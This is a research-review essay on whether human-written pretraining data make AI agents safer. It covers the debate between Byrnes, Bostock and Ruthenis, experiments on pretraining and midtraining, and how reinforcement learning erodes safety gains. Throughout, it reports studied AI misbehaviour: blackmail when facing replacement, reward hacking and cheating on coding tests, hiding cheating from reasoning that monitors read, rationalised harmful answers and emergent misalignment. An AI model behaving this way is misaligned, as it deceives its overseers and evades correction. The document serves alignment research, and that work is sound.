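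On this account, a character affects which actions an agent considers and which one it picks. If a baby is crawling between a robot and the coffee machine, a robot with a friendly character will either not think of kicking the baby aside or reject the idea. But a superintelligence would have concepts that no character in its training data had. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what today's Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". No text records how a decent character would answer, so the model would have to extrapolate.

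People growing into superintelligences would have to extrapolate too, but Bostock thinks they would do it differently. In his account, which he admits is incomplete, a person has a picture of how the world is and a picture of how it ought to be, and revises both while trying to keep them consistent. Rewarding a model for solving programming and maths problems is a very different process, and he sees no reason for it to lead to the same values. He compares this to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and having a friend later shoot an arrow at the same wall. The arrow will probably miss the paint, even if nobody knows where the paint is. He also thinks that human values are complicated and that a near miss would be disastrous.

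Commenters questioned whether the model would have to start afresh. One argued that it won't suddenly notice that it has become superintelligent and begin predicting what a superintelligence would do. Developers would have been reinforcing its motives and quirks all along, and most of these would persist. A model that had only been feigning virtue might turn on people once it had enough power, but it would have been misaligned from the start. This is a good argument against a sudden break but a weaker one against gradual drift. If each of 100 rounds of training preserved 99% of a trait, and nothing restored what was lost, only about 37% of the trait would remain.

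Bostock also relies on traits persisting. His most confident forecast is that Claude Opus 5, then unreleased, and its successors will keep a drive to write code for Anthropic up to the end, because RL will keep reinforcing it. So he and the commenter agree that training can make a drive last, but disagree about whether it will comparably reinforce concern for people.

Another commenter pointed out that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either, so the argument might equally rule out making humans much smarter. A third noted that short-term rewards and long-term aims seem to be separate in current models. On this view, developers could train an extremely strong coding model to pursue any of several visions of the future without making it worse at coding. If so, heavy training on code need not push a model's larger values in any particular direction. Developers might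 also avoid the problem by aiming for trustworthy AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, a kind of character that human text does contain, and leaving the design of safe superintelligence to them.

### Evidence about the wrong kind of system

Ruthenis goes further than either of them in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He says the classic fears about AI were always about systems that, like people, can plot silently, working out which actions would bring about the world they want. Optimists had argued that training language models doesn't produce such hidden plotting. Ruthenis agrees, but concludes that language models are not on the way to AGI, and that studying them therefore reveals almost nothing about it.

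In his view, the same missing capacity keeps language models both safe and limited. He wrote that with the training methods of the time, developers could scale the models up a thousandfold without danger of a catastrophic accident, but the models would never invent new fields of science. Any change that removed this limit would also make them unsafe. He worries that a researcher who has correctly concluded that language models are safe will make a small improvement to the architecture, still think of the result as a language model, and not notice that the reasons for the conclusion no longer apply.

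If Ruthenis is right, neither safe nor dangerous behaviour today is evidence about whether the human-prior claim holds for AGI. Experiments could still test the claim for today's agents, which matters because people already rely on those agents.

Critics in the comments thought that "nearly no data" was too strong, and Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate. One suggested that researchers could learn a good deal about AGI from carefully designed experiments on current models. The same critic described how a limit that makes a language model safe could still leave it very capable. The model might do all its serious planning in written notes that people can read, and be unable to plan much between one written token and the next, so it could not plot in secret. The critic put the chance of an AI that has this weakness but could automate research at about 15%,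 and another commenter thought it was much higher.

### What would count against the critics

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) put the demand for refuting results most bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop alien goals and eventually kill everyone. If a theory of that kind makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the dispute, since they were defending their own company against people who say its work will destroy the world. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, and a sound argument can come before any experiment. But Byrnes, Bostock and Ruthenis all rely on premises about how language models learn, and those premises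 can be tested.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained for it, yet cite misbehaviour as evidence for their theory. Some asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour has probability 0.10 if the pessimists are right and 0.02 if the optimists are. Seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of pessimism by 5, while not seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of optimism by only about 1.09 (0.98/0.90). But if seeing the misbehaviour would be evidence for pessimism, not seeing it must be at least slight evidence for optimism.

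Byrnes takes the position that it is exactly 1. Liron told him that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had slightly changed his outlook, because he had expected agents to pursue even simple tasks in dangerous ways. Byrnes answered that Claude's niceness was "not evidence one way or the other" about more powerful AI. This follows from his either/or. As long as models mainly imitate people, he expects them to be about as nice as his opponents expect. A little ruthlessness would not surprise him either, because he thinks RL already adds some. Very little that today's models could do would therefore contradict his view, and he has been reluctant to make other near-term forecasts. When Liron suggested that unemployment above 10 or 20% would mean the dangerous kind of AI had arrived, Byrnes declined to commit himself.

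He did name three results when a commenter asked what would change his mind. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RL from random parameters, and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would "probably" be confused if a model had been through so much RL that its written reasoning was unrecognisable in any language, and it still wasn't psychopathic. He would "maybe" be confused if RL produced results that the base model had only a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of reaching, which would take about 332 bits of information. For comparison, he cites research suggesting that the base model, given a thousand attempts, can usually find the answers that an RL-trained model gets on its first attempt. Picking one attempt in a thousand takes only about 10 bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$.

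Byrnes stressed that a result could confuse him without changing his mind, because he might find an explanation. The result that would confuse him most would also count against the human-prior claim, because the agent would be safe without any human text. The other two results would count against Byrnes's view and support the claim, so they are better tests of this dispute.

A model that goes far beyond human data and stays non-ruthless would be the obvious evidence against him, but he could explain it away in several ways. He could say it had not gone far enough. Nobody can sample a base model $10^{100}$ times, so the two sides would have to agree on a practical bar, such as tasks the base model never solves in a million attempts (about 20 bits). He could say the model was behaving well only because people might be watching, which is what he expects of a superintelligence. But he also says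 that if researchers had a way to detect scheming inside such a system, they would "definitely" find it. A detector that worked on models deliberately trained to scheme, and then found nothing in the system under test, would contradict him. Finally, he could say somebody had invented the missing safety technique, so both sides would need to list beforehand which techniques count as ordinary.

His claims about ability are easier to test. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He strongly predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The model's parameters stay fixed while it reads, so he argues that it must make sense of the whole unfamiliar subject again for each token it produces, in a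 limited number of steps. A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that RL could teach it to write useful ones. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He thinks new knowledge requires constant changes to parameters, and he expects those changes to erase a model's niceness. If the model succeeded, he would lose a main reason for thinking the changes are necessary.

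Some developers expect models to start learning continually soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. A model that kept learning from its own work for months and remained decent would count against Byrnes's view, but only if everyone had agreed beforehand on what counts as continual learning. When a commenter pointed to a Sakana AI method that quickly turns new documents into changes to a model's parameters, Byrnes said it was not "real" continual learning.

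Bostock names no result that would refute him, and one of his opening remarks suggests there may be none: "If the Persona Selection Model is false, we die in a different way." His confident forecast about Claude doesn't test his argument, because nearly everyone expects a commercial model to keep doing its job. But his argument does imply a testable prediction about smaller leaps. Researchers could remove a whole field, such as medicine, from a model's pretraining data, teach the model that field by RL on problems with checkable answers, and then ask it about ethical questions that arise only there. Bostock should expect its judgements to differ from those of decent people who learned the field in the ordinary way. If they repeatedly matched, his claim that the two kinds of learning lead to different values would look weaker, although he could reply that the leap to superintelligence is much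 larger.

A language model that invented a new scientific field and stayed safe would most clearly refute Ruthenis's forecast. But he made the forecast on the condition that developers kept the training methods of 2023, and they have since added a lot of RL on tasks with checkable answers. He would have to say whether that change moved language models into the class of systems he considers dangerous. If it did, the behaviour of current agents is evidence about that class. If it didn't, his forecast still applies to language models, and such a model would refute it.

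## Would equal misbehaviour across pretraining data count against it?

The human-prior claim is partly about today's agents. If human-derived priors make these agents behave better, then changing a model's pretraining data should change how often the finished agent misbehaves. If researchers gave identical post-training to several models that differed only in their pretraining data, and the models misbehaved equally often, the causal version of the claim would be false, at least for those data and tests.

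Equal misbehaviour would not count against the claim where post-training had already shown the models what to do, because the claim does not imply a difference in those cases. Baines and colleagues used a trading game to test whether models followed a fair-trading charter with seven clauses. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and another on unrelated text, then fine-tuned both on examples that demonstrated five of the clauses. Both copies learned those five fully. On the other two, the first copy followed the charter 53% of the time and the second 19%. Anyone who tested only the five demonstrated clauses would have concluded that the midtraining made no difference.

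A model can also be too weak to show an effect. Baines and colleagues midtrained the small model Gemma-3-4B on different amounts of text, up to 50 million tokens, and none changed its choices, although the same kind of text affected larger models.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. This view competes with the human-prior claim because it predicts that, even in a good test, models with different pretraining data will behave much alike after full post-training.

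### Four models and 4,174 questions

Tice and colleagues call their study the first controlled test of whether training on text about AI affects a model's alignment. They compared four small models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training. The models differed mainly in the text about AI that their training data included.

One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to replace it. The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. Language models generated almost 15 million of these documents, in forms such as research papers, news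 articles, textbook chapters and film synopses.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. It based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and each of these had about 2,800 matching documents in each synthetic set. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect carries over to new questions. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, half of which reversed the order of the options.

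They then gave all four models the same post-training, with no RL. They instructed each post-trained model to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. The table gives the misbehaviour rates.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
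| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training, when the unfiltered model was still at 34% and the model with aligned examples was at 9%. With the plainer instruction "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41% and 12%. The model with misaligned examples ended up below the unfiltered one, a reversal the researchers did not expect. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on nearly 1.9 million more conversations, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the rates generally stayed the same.

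Adding synthetic text late in training had an even larger effect on base models. The researchers trained copies of the unfiltered model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. On the article questions, the copy trained on aligned examples misbehaved 0.9% of the time, and the copy trained on misaligned examples did so 73.5% of the time. Their training differed only in the last 0.2%. For text about AI, and for base models answering this kind of question, the causal version of the claim has strong support.

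One pair of models misbehaved equally often on the textbook questions. The unfiltered base model and the one with misaligned examples throughout its training both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time. This equality depended on when the misaligned documents appeared in training, because the rate was 60% when the researchers added them only during midtraining and 68% when they added them at the very end. A study with only the first pair would have missed an effect of 20 points or more, and its result would have seemed to refute the causal version.

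### What the comparison leaves out

All four models were trained on plenty of human text, so the comparison concerns only the writing about AI within it. The results fit poorly with the directional version. Existing web writing about AI seems to have raised the misbehaviour rate, since removing most of it lowered the rate on both sets of questions. The documents that lowered the rate most were ones that language models wrote to order. A defender can reply that the claim concerns motives learned from writing about people, and that the filtered model was still trained on nearly all of that writing. This is a fair reply, but if writing about AI is irrelevant to the claim, the drop to 9% is no evidence for it either.

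The filter was also crude. It removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous" or "kills". For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free networking course. The filter therefore removed some science, software and military writing as well as stories about evil machines, and losing that other writing may explain some of the drop.

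Another difficulty is guessing. A model that picks at random between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time. Let $k$ be the share of questions that a model understands well enough for its tendencies to decide the answer, and $m$ its misbehaviour rate on those. If it guesses on the rest, its observed rate is

$$r = km + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

When two models have the same $k$, the observed gap between them is $k$ times the true one. If both understand only a fifth of the questions, a true gap of 50 points appears as 10. If their understanding differs, a real gap can disappear. A model with $k = 0.8$ and $m = 0.4$ scores 42%, and so does one with $k = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, although the first is four times as likely to misbehave when it understands the question.

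The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with misaligned examples 51%, both close enough to 50% that the models may have been guessing. The unfiltered model was also the most inclined to choose an option because of its position. But guessing cannot fully explain the results, because the late additions moved the rate far from 50% in both directions. The questions are also clear to a more capable model, GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI.

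Some readers of an early draft suspected that the aligned documents were too similar to the questions, and Tice and colleagues concede that this may be the main reason the documents worked so well. They also tried two collections of stories on models with filtered data. One had 5,219 versions of out-of-copyright fiction with a kindly AI added, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, and the researchers then told the model that it was this being. Both collections did much worse than the documents about AI dilemmas, though the second improved somewhat on the unfiltered model.

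Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction is mostly plot and scenery, and that small models may struggle to apply its lessons to high-stakes choices. Either explanation would limit what these models could have learned from human literature about acting as an AI. The result on the textbook questions is the best evidence against the suspicion about similarity, but it is only partial evidence, because the textbook is also about AI safety and its questions probably pose many of the same dilemmas in the same two-option form.

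The same study found much smaller differences on other measures. On a personality test, the four base models scored similarly on the five traits psychologists most often use, such as agreeableness and openness. The researchers concluded that their aligned documents may have had a fairly narrow effect.

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to try dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model whose pretraining data included millions of documents about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

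This result comes closer than any other in the study to equal misbehaviour across pretraining data. But the fine-tuning had directly taught the models harmful conduct, so the result has little bearing on the causal version of the claim, which the earlier comparisons support. It does count against the idea that good pretraining protects a model from later training in harmful conduct.

### One run for each model

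The study reports standard errors of about two points or less for the base models. These measure how much a model's rate varied across the eight question formats, not how much it would vary if the model were retrained with a different random start or data order. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training, but they cite other work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across random starts.

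One reason for caution is that their model with misaligned examples became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although it was still training on the same proportion of misaligned documents. They found no obvious explanation.

The study did not measure how much misbehaviour rates vary between repeated runs of the same recipe. Suppose their standard deviation were 5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 7 points ($5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$). The 36-point drop from the aligned documents would be about five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance, while the 6-point increase from adding misaligned documents throughout training would be less than one standard error.

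The 14-point drop from filtering is about two standard errors. This is suggestive, but it is the study's only evidence that existing writing about AI does harm. The drop on the textbook questions was 18 points, but it came from the same two models, so this is not an independent replication. After post-training, the difference on the article questions was only 6 points. The case against the directional version is therefore worth taking seriously, but it needs more training runs.

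### Larger models and agents

This study had a small model answer multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether the model would behave the same way when working as an agent with tools on a long task. Geodesic, the research group behind the study, named a likely cause of failure in a funding proposal: its early results might not extend to larger models and more realistic tests.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on this question. The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues' dataset (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, including RL on tasks with checkable answers, but no safety training.

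On the two-option questions, the model trained with aligned documents did best and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. Compared with the original study, the differences between models were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action far more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The researchers also ran seven kinds of chat evaluation, including one in which a model facing replacement had the chance to blackmail someone. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly on five of the seven. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. If that pattern is real, training on documents about AI dilemmas improved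 the models' behaviour whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. This would support an odd form of the causal version, but it would be hard to reconcile with the simplest account of personas, in which a model becomes more like the AI characters in its training data.

The agentic tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Of the published results, this is the closest to the equal misbehaviour that would count against the human-prior claim, and it comes from the kind of test that matters most. It also fits the AI Futures Project's view better than the view that pretraining data largely determine an agent's behaviour.

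This result is still much weaker than a refutation. Each condition had one run, and the documents were few compared with the usual training data for a model of this kind. All three copies had the same human text in pretraining. The average also hides differences in opposite directions, since the copy with aligned documents did best on two of the agentic tests and worst on another. The experiment does not show whether the RL removed an earlier effect.

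Anthropic reports better results with other documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). It found that Claude became more aligned after training on documents about its constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably, even though these documents were very unlike the tests. Training on prompts that closely resembled the blackmail test could greatly reduce blackmail, but it did not improve results on a separate assessment. This supports the worry that a model can do well on questions close to its training data without changing much elsewhere.

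Stories therefore seem to have helped Claude but did little for the small models in the original study. Outsiders cannot easily find out why the results differed. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says Anthropic did not describe its work in enough detail for others to replicate it.

The result can also depend on when researchers run the test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on material encouraging compassion for animals, either as documents or as questions with answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The difference disappeared after both were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, so a test run only then would have missed it. The comparison was uneven, because the first model had learned from about 5.1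 million relevant tokens and the second from about 0.2 million.

### A control without human text

The cleanest control would be an equally capable model trained without human text. None of these experiments includes one, and no such comparison seems to exist.

An agent trained by RL from random parameters could not take any of the tests above. Researchers could instead compare it with a language model in a simulated world where each can cheat or disable its off switch, but the two would differ in far more than their exposure to human values. The language model would know what an off switch is for, while the other agent would know only what had previously led to reward, so equal rates of tampering with the switch would be hard to interpret.

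Synthetic text looks more promising because a model can learn language from it, but text written by a language model carries much of what that model learned from people. Models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the documents about misaligned AI in Tice and colleagues' study, and even the villains in those documents follow human ideas of villainy. A simple program could instead generate logic puzzles, arithmetic or records of a physics simulation. Such data would contain no human motives, but a model trained only on it would not understand an email about its replacement.

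Non-text data have similar problems. Video usually shows people and how they treat each other. Protein sequences and weather records do not, but they would not teach a model to manage a company's inbox. The more thoroughly researchers remove human influence, the less able the model becomes to take a test written in human language. Teaching it the language afterwards would reintroduce some human norms.

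Open-ended tasks create the opposite problem from guessing, because a model that doesn't understand what is going on will usually fail to do anything harmful. If a model can carry out the harmful action in a share $k$ of cases, and does so in a share $m$ of those, the observed misbehaviour rate is $km$. A capable agent with $k = 0.8$ and $m = 0.1$ misbehaves 8% of the time. So does a weak one with $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.8$, even though it takes most of the opportunities it can use. Equal rates would mean very little unless the researchers also measured $k$, for instance by telling each model to perform the harmful action and counting how often it succeeded.

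In a more practical experiment, researchers could train several models, each on less writing about human motives than the last. They would remove text such as novels, memoirs, advice columns and court judgments, and replace it with code, manuals and technical papers. They would check that the models had similar abilities and then give them the same post-training. If human motives in text make agents safer, the models trained on less of this writing should misbehave more.

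A convincing version of the experiment would have to remove nearly all writing about human motives from the training data. Otherwise, a defender could say that the remaining amount was enough, and there is some evidence for this. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of training lowered the misbehaviour rate from 45% to 0.9%, though those tokens made up less than a tenth of 1% of the model's training data. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how much of this writing could remain.

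### What it takes to show that two rates are equal

When a difference is not statistically significant, the data have not ruled out a true difference of zero, but they may not have ruled out a large one either. Readers often wrongly take such a result to mean that there was no difference.

Suppose again that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that one model trained on each kind of data misbehaves 30% of the time. The observed gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about ±14 points. Three runs of each kind would narrow it to about ±8 points. If the true gap were 5 points, an ordinary significance test on those six models would miss it about 77% of the time.

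More test questions would not help much, because with 4,174 questions the error from the choice of questions is already less than one point. The uncertainty comes from training, so only more training runs can reduce it.

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would still call no difference, and then declare the rates equal only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside the margin. A small or noisy study has a wide interval, so it fails to show equality, whereas its result in an ordinary test would often be taken as evidence of no effect.

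Take a margin of 5 points, a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equality when the true gap is as large as the margin, and an 80% chance of correctly declaring it when the true gap is zero. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ for the margin, the usual normal approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 5^2 \times 8.57}{5^2} \approx 17.1$$

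The two constants are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Rounding up gives 18 runs per arm, or 36 for two kinds of data. Tice and colleagues put a full run at about 20,000 hours on a single high-end processor, so the experiment would take about 720,000 processor-hours. At their assumed price of $1.75 an hour, it would cost $1.26 million, for models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

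The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A margin of 10 points, or a standard deviation of 2.5, would reduce it to 5 per arm, while a standard deviation of 10 would increase it to 69. If the true gap were 2 points, which is within the 5-point margin, an experiment with 18 runs per arm would confirm equality only about 56% of the time.

A fixed margin in percentage points also makes little sense for agents that rarely misbehave. If one agent misbehaves in 0.2% of cases and another in 4%, they would count as equal within a 5-point margin, although the second misbehaves twenty times as often. For agents close to release, researchers would do better to set the margin as a ratio, such as one rate being no more than twice the other. They would also need many more test cases to measure such small rates.

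Experiments with midtraining would take less compute. Midtraining accounts for about 9% of the training tokens in Tice and colleagues' study, so if compute is proportional to tokens, 36 midtraining runs would take about 65,000 hours before any post-training. The group says in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that it is moving away from full pretraining runs, partly because midtraining can do the job. But runs that start from the same pretrained model share its human text and any peculiarities it has, so they can test the effect of adding new documents but not the effect of the human text itself.

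Large differences are much easier to establish. With the same standard deviation, two or three runs per arm would usually reveal a true gap of 15 points and would take roughly 100,000 hours. A research group with a limited budget can therefore show that pretraining data matter but not that they don't. We would expect a lack of published equivalence results even if the causal version were false, so this lack should not raise anyone's confidence in the claim.

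## Would an advantage that vanishes under more reinforcement learning count against it?

Most experiments on pretraining data measured the safety gap once, at the end of a fixed training recipe, and Tice and colleagues used no RL. Companies keep adding RL to their agents, and Byrnes expects that enough of it will erase any decency a model learned from people. According to the persistent version of the human-prior claim, that decency would survive. Testing this version requires measuring the gap as the amount of RL increases.

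### The gap as a curve

Let $r$ be the amount of RL, and let $m_C(r)$ and $m_H(r)$ be the misbehaviour rates, after that much RL, of the control and of the model with the human-derived prior. Both models must get the same tasks, graders and number of training steps. The gap is then

$$A(r) = m_C(r) - m_H(r)$$

The table gives three invented curves in percentage points, with $r$ in thousands of steps. The plateau follows $8 + 12 \times 2^{-r}$, the steady halving follows $20 \times 2^{-r/2}$, and the change of sign follows $20 - 5r$.

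| RL steps | Plateau | Steady halving | Change of sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 1 | −20 |

If the human prior's advantage plateaus, it lasts, and the persistent version of the claim holds. If the advantage keeps halving, it is real but temporary, so its value depends on how much RL a developer uses. If the advantage changes sign, the human prior eventually makes the agent worse than the control. That could happen if, for example, a model that knows more about people learns faster how to fool a human grader.

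At 2,000 steps the three curves are within a point of each other, too close for any affordable experiment to tell apart. Even at 8,000 steps, the plateau and halving curves differ by only 7 points, while three runs of each model would leave an uncertainty of about ±8 points, given the run-to-run variation assumed earlier.

Whether the advantage vanishes also depends on how it is measured. Suppose RL lowers the control's rate of misbehavior from 40% to 4% and then 0.4%, and the other model's from 20% to 2% and then 0.2%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 0.2, but the control still misbehaves twice as often, so a study should report both the gap and the ratio.

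### Two ways to reach zero

Suppose a control starts at 30% and a model with a human prior starts at 10%. RL could close the gap by bringing both to 0.5%, in which case post-training has made the prior unnecessary, or by bringing both to 70%, in which case the prior has failed. Both results refute the persistent version, but only the failure, which Byrnes predicts, also refutes the sufficient version. Publishing only the gap leaves out the two rates, which are what a developer most needs to know.

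Work at OpenAI shows how the prior might become unnecessary. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to target beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and say that these persist under adversarial pressure. If the same RL worked equally well on a model with very different pretraining, the improvements would be due to the RL rather than the prior, but that comparison has not yet been made.

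The type of behaviour that RL rewards matters as much as the amount of RL. A developer may reward good conduct, reward correct maths answers without regard to conduct, or reward misbehaviour, usually by accident, as when a program can pass a coding task's tests by cheating. Surviving RL for honesty is an easy test, because even a weak prior would probably survive training that agrees with it. The claim that the advantage persists needs to be tested under RL that rewards misbehaviour.

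### When the training is friendly or neutral

For *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic put four versions of a Haiku-class model through RL in environments chosen to teach harmlessness. Before the RL, the baseline version trained only on generic conversations. The other three trained first on documents about Claude's constitution, and then on the same generic conversations, on conversations about harmlessness, or on conversations about the model's own values. The baseline improved during RL, but the other three kept their advantage throughout. The researchers concluded that the documents and the RL reinforced each other.

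This looks like a plateau, but the RL rewarded roughly what the documents recommended. Anthropic neither claims nor believes that its methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by special-casing the tests. In separate work from August 2026, Claude devised fixes for alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

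OpenAI's experiment on models the size of o4-mini is closer to neutral, because its RL covered only maths, coding and reasoning. On the two-option questions, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy with no added documents stayed level or declined slightly during RL, while the copy trained on misaligned documents improved and then got worse. Scores on the chat tests generally rose during RL, except on the blackmail test. OpenAI concluded that, outside the original questions, more RL had a larger effect than the documents. In chat, the small gap mostly accompanied improving behaviour, so the prior looks closer to unnecessary than to failed. Nobody has explained why RL on maths and code should improve behaviour.

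In the trading game, RL without written-out reasoning had nearly erased the effect of the charter documents. Baines and colleagues also tried RL with written-out reasoning. The charter-trained model began with a moderate advantage over the control, and this advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps. In its reasoning, the model often discussed the charter, sometimes using phrases it had been trained on only during midtraining, and then chose the most profitable option anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

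### When the training rewards misbehaviour

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the closest published test of the curve under hostile conditions in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught a short constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model that had already been through post-training. The constitution's rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The training used synthetic documents, example answers and 60 steps of RL in which another model graded how well the answers followed the constitution. The original gpt-oss-20b served as the control.

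The researchers then rewarded both models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while penalising answers to the same requests in plain form. Before this RL, the control gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of a separate set of rewritten requests, and the character-trained models did so less often. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% for the control and 60% for the character-trained models, and after 120 steps they were about equal.

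The gap was at most 8 points at the start, 22 points halfway through and roughly zero at the end. None of the three invented curves has this shape, but a delay would produce it. If both models deteriorate in the same way but one starts later, the gap widens and then closes. Someone who stopped the experiment at 60 steps would have concluded that RL strengthened the advantage of character training.

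The delay did not depend on the rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was about as slow to learn. In another variant, the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, and the character-trained models still reached 65% by the end. These models retained knowledge of the rules they were breaking, but 92% of their harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the control was 34%.

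In a second experiment, the models were trained with RL on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. The control's cheating rate on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. But on text tasks unlike the training environments, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", they still cheated about half as often as the control. After the RL on harmful requests, lying increased in the control but barely in the character-trained models. The advantage disappeared where RL rewarded the misbehaviour, but part of it remained on some other tests. However, the RL on harmful requests made every model more likely to take harmful actions in a test of agents.

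One curve is therefore not enough to judge the persistent version of the claim. A developer who finds and removes the bad environments might still benefit from any advantage that remains elsewhere, or from the delay in losing it. Neither would help much against misbehaviour that training keeps rewarding without anyone noticing.

Uneven detection can also distort the curve. On one of the two coding benchmarks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the control's. If two models both cheat 40% of the time, and a monitor catches 90% of one model's cheating and 60% of the other's, the measured rates are 36% and 24% even though the true rates are equal. Researchers can avoid this problem on that benchmark by counting passed tests directly, since a model cannot honestly pass a test that contradicts its task. Khursheed and colleagues cite Colognese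 and Ward (2026), who similarly found that once models had learned to cheat, those with anti-cheating characters more often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

The study used one model of 20 billion parameters, with one training run per constitution and deliberately artificial RL. More fundamentally, both arms had the same pretraining. The prior being tested was a character added to a finished model, so the result applies to priors learned from human text only by analogy.

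Reward hacking can also do damage well beyond the tasks where a model learns it, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues studied in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, further fine-tuning to repair the misaligned models did not generalise beyond chat-like settings. Tests in conversation could therefore understate the level of misbehaviour, because two repaired models could both look safe there, with a gap of zero between them, while remaining unsafe as agents. Where RL rewards cheating, the finding also counts against the version of the claim that human-derived priors are sufficient for safety, because pretraining on human text did not prevent the misalignment.

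*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that misalignment rose when a model began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. The number of RL steps is therefore an incomplete measure of pressure, since two models can train for the same number of steps and only one may learn to hack.

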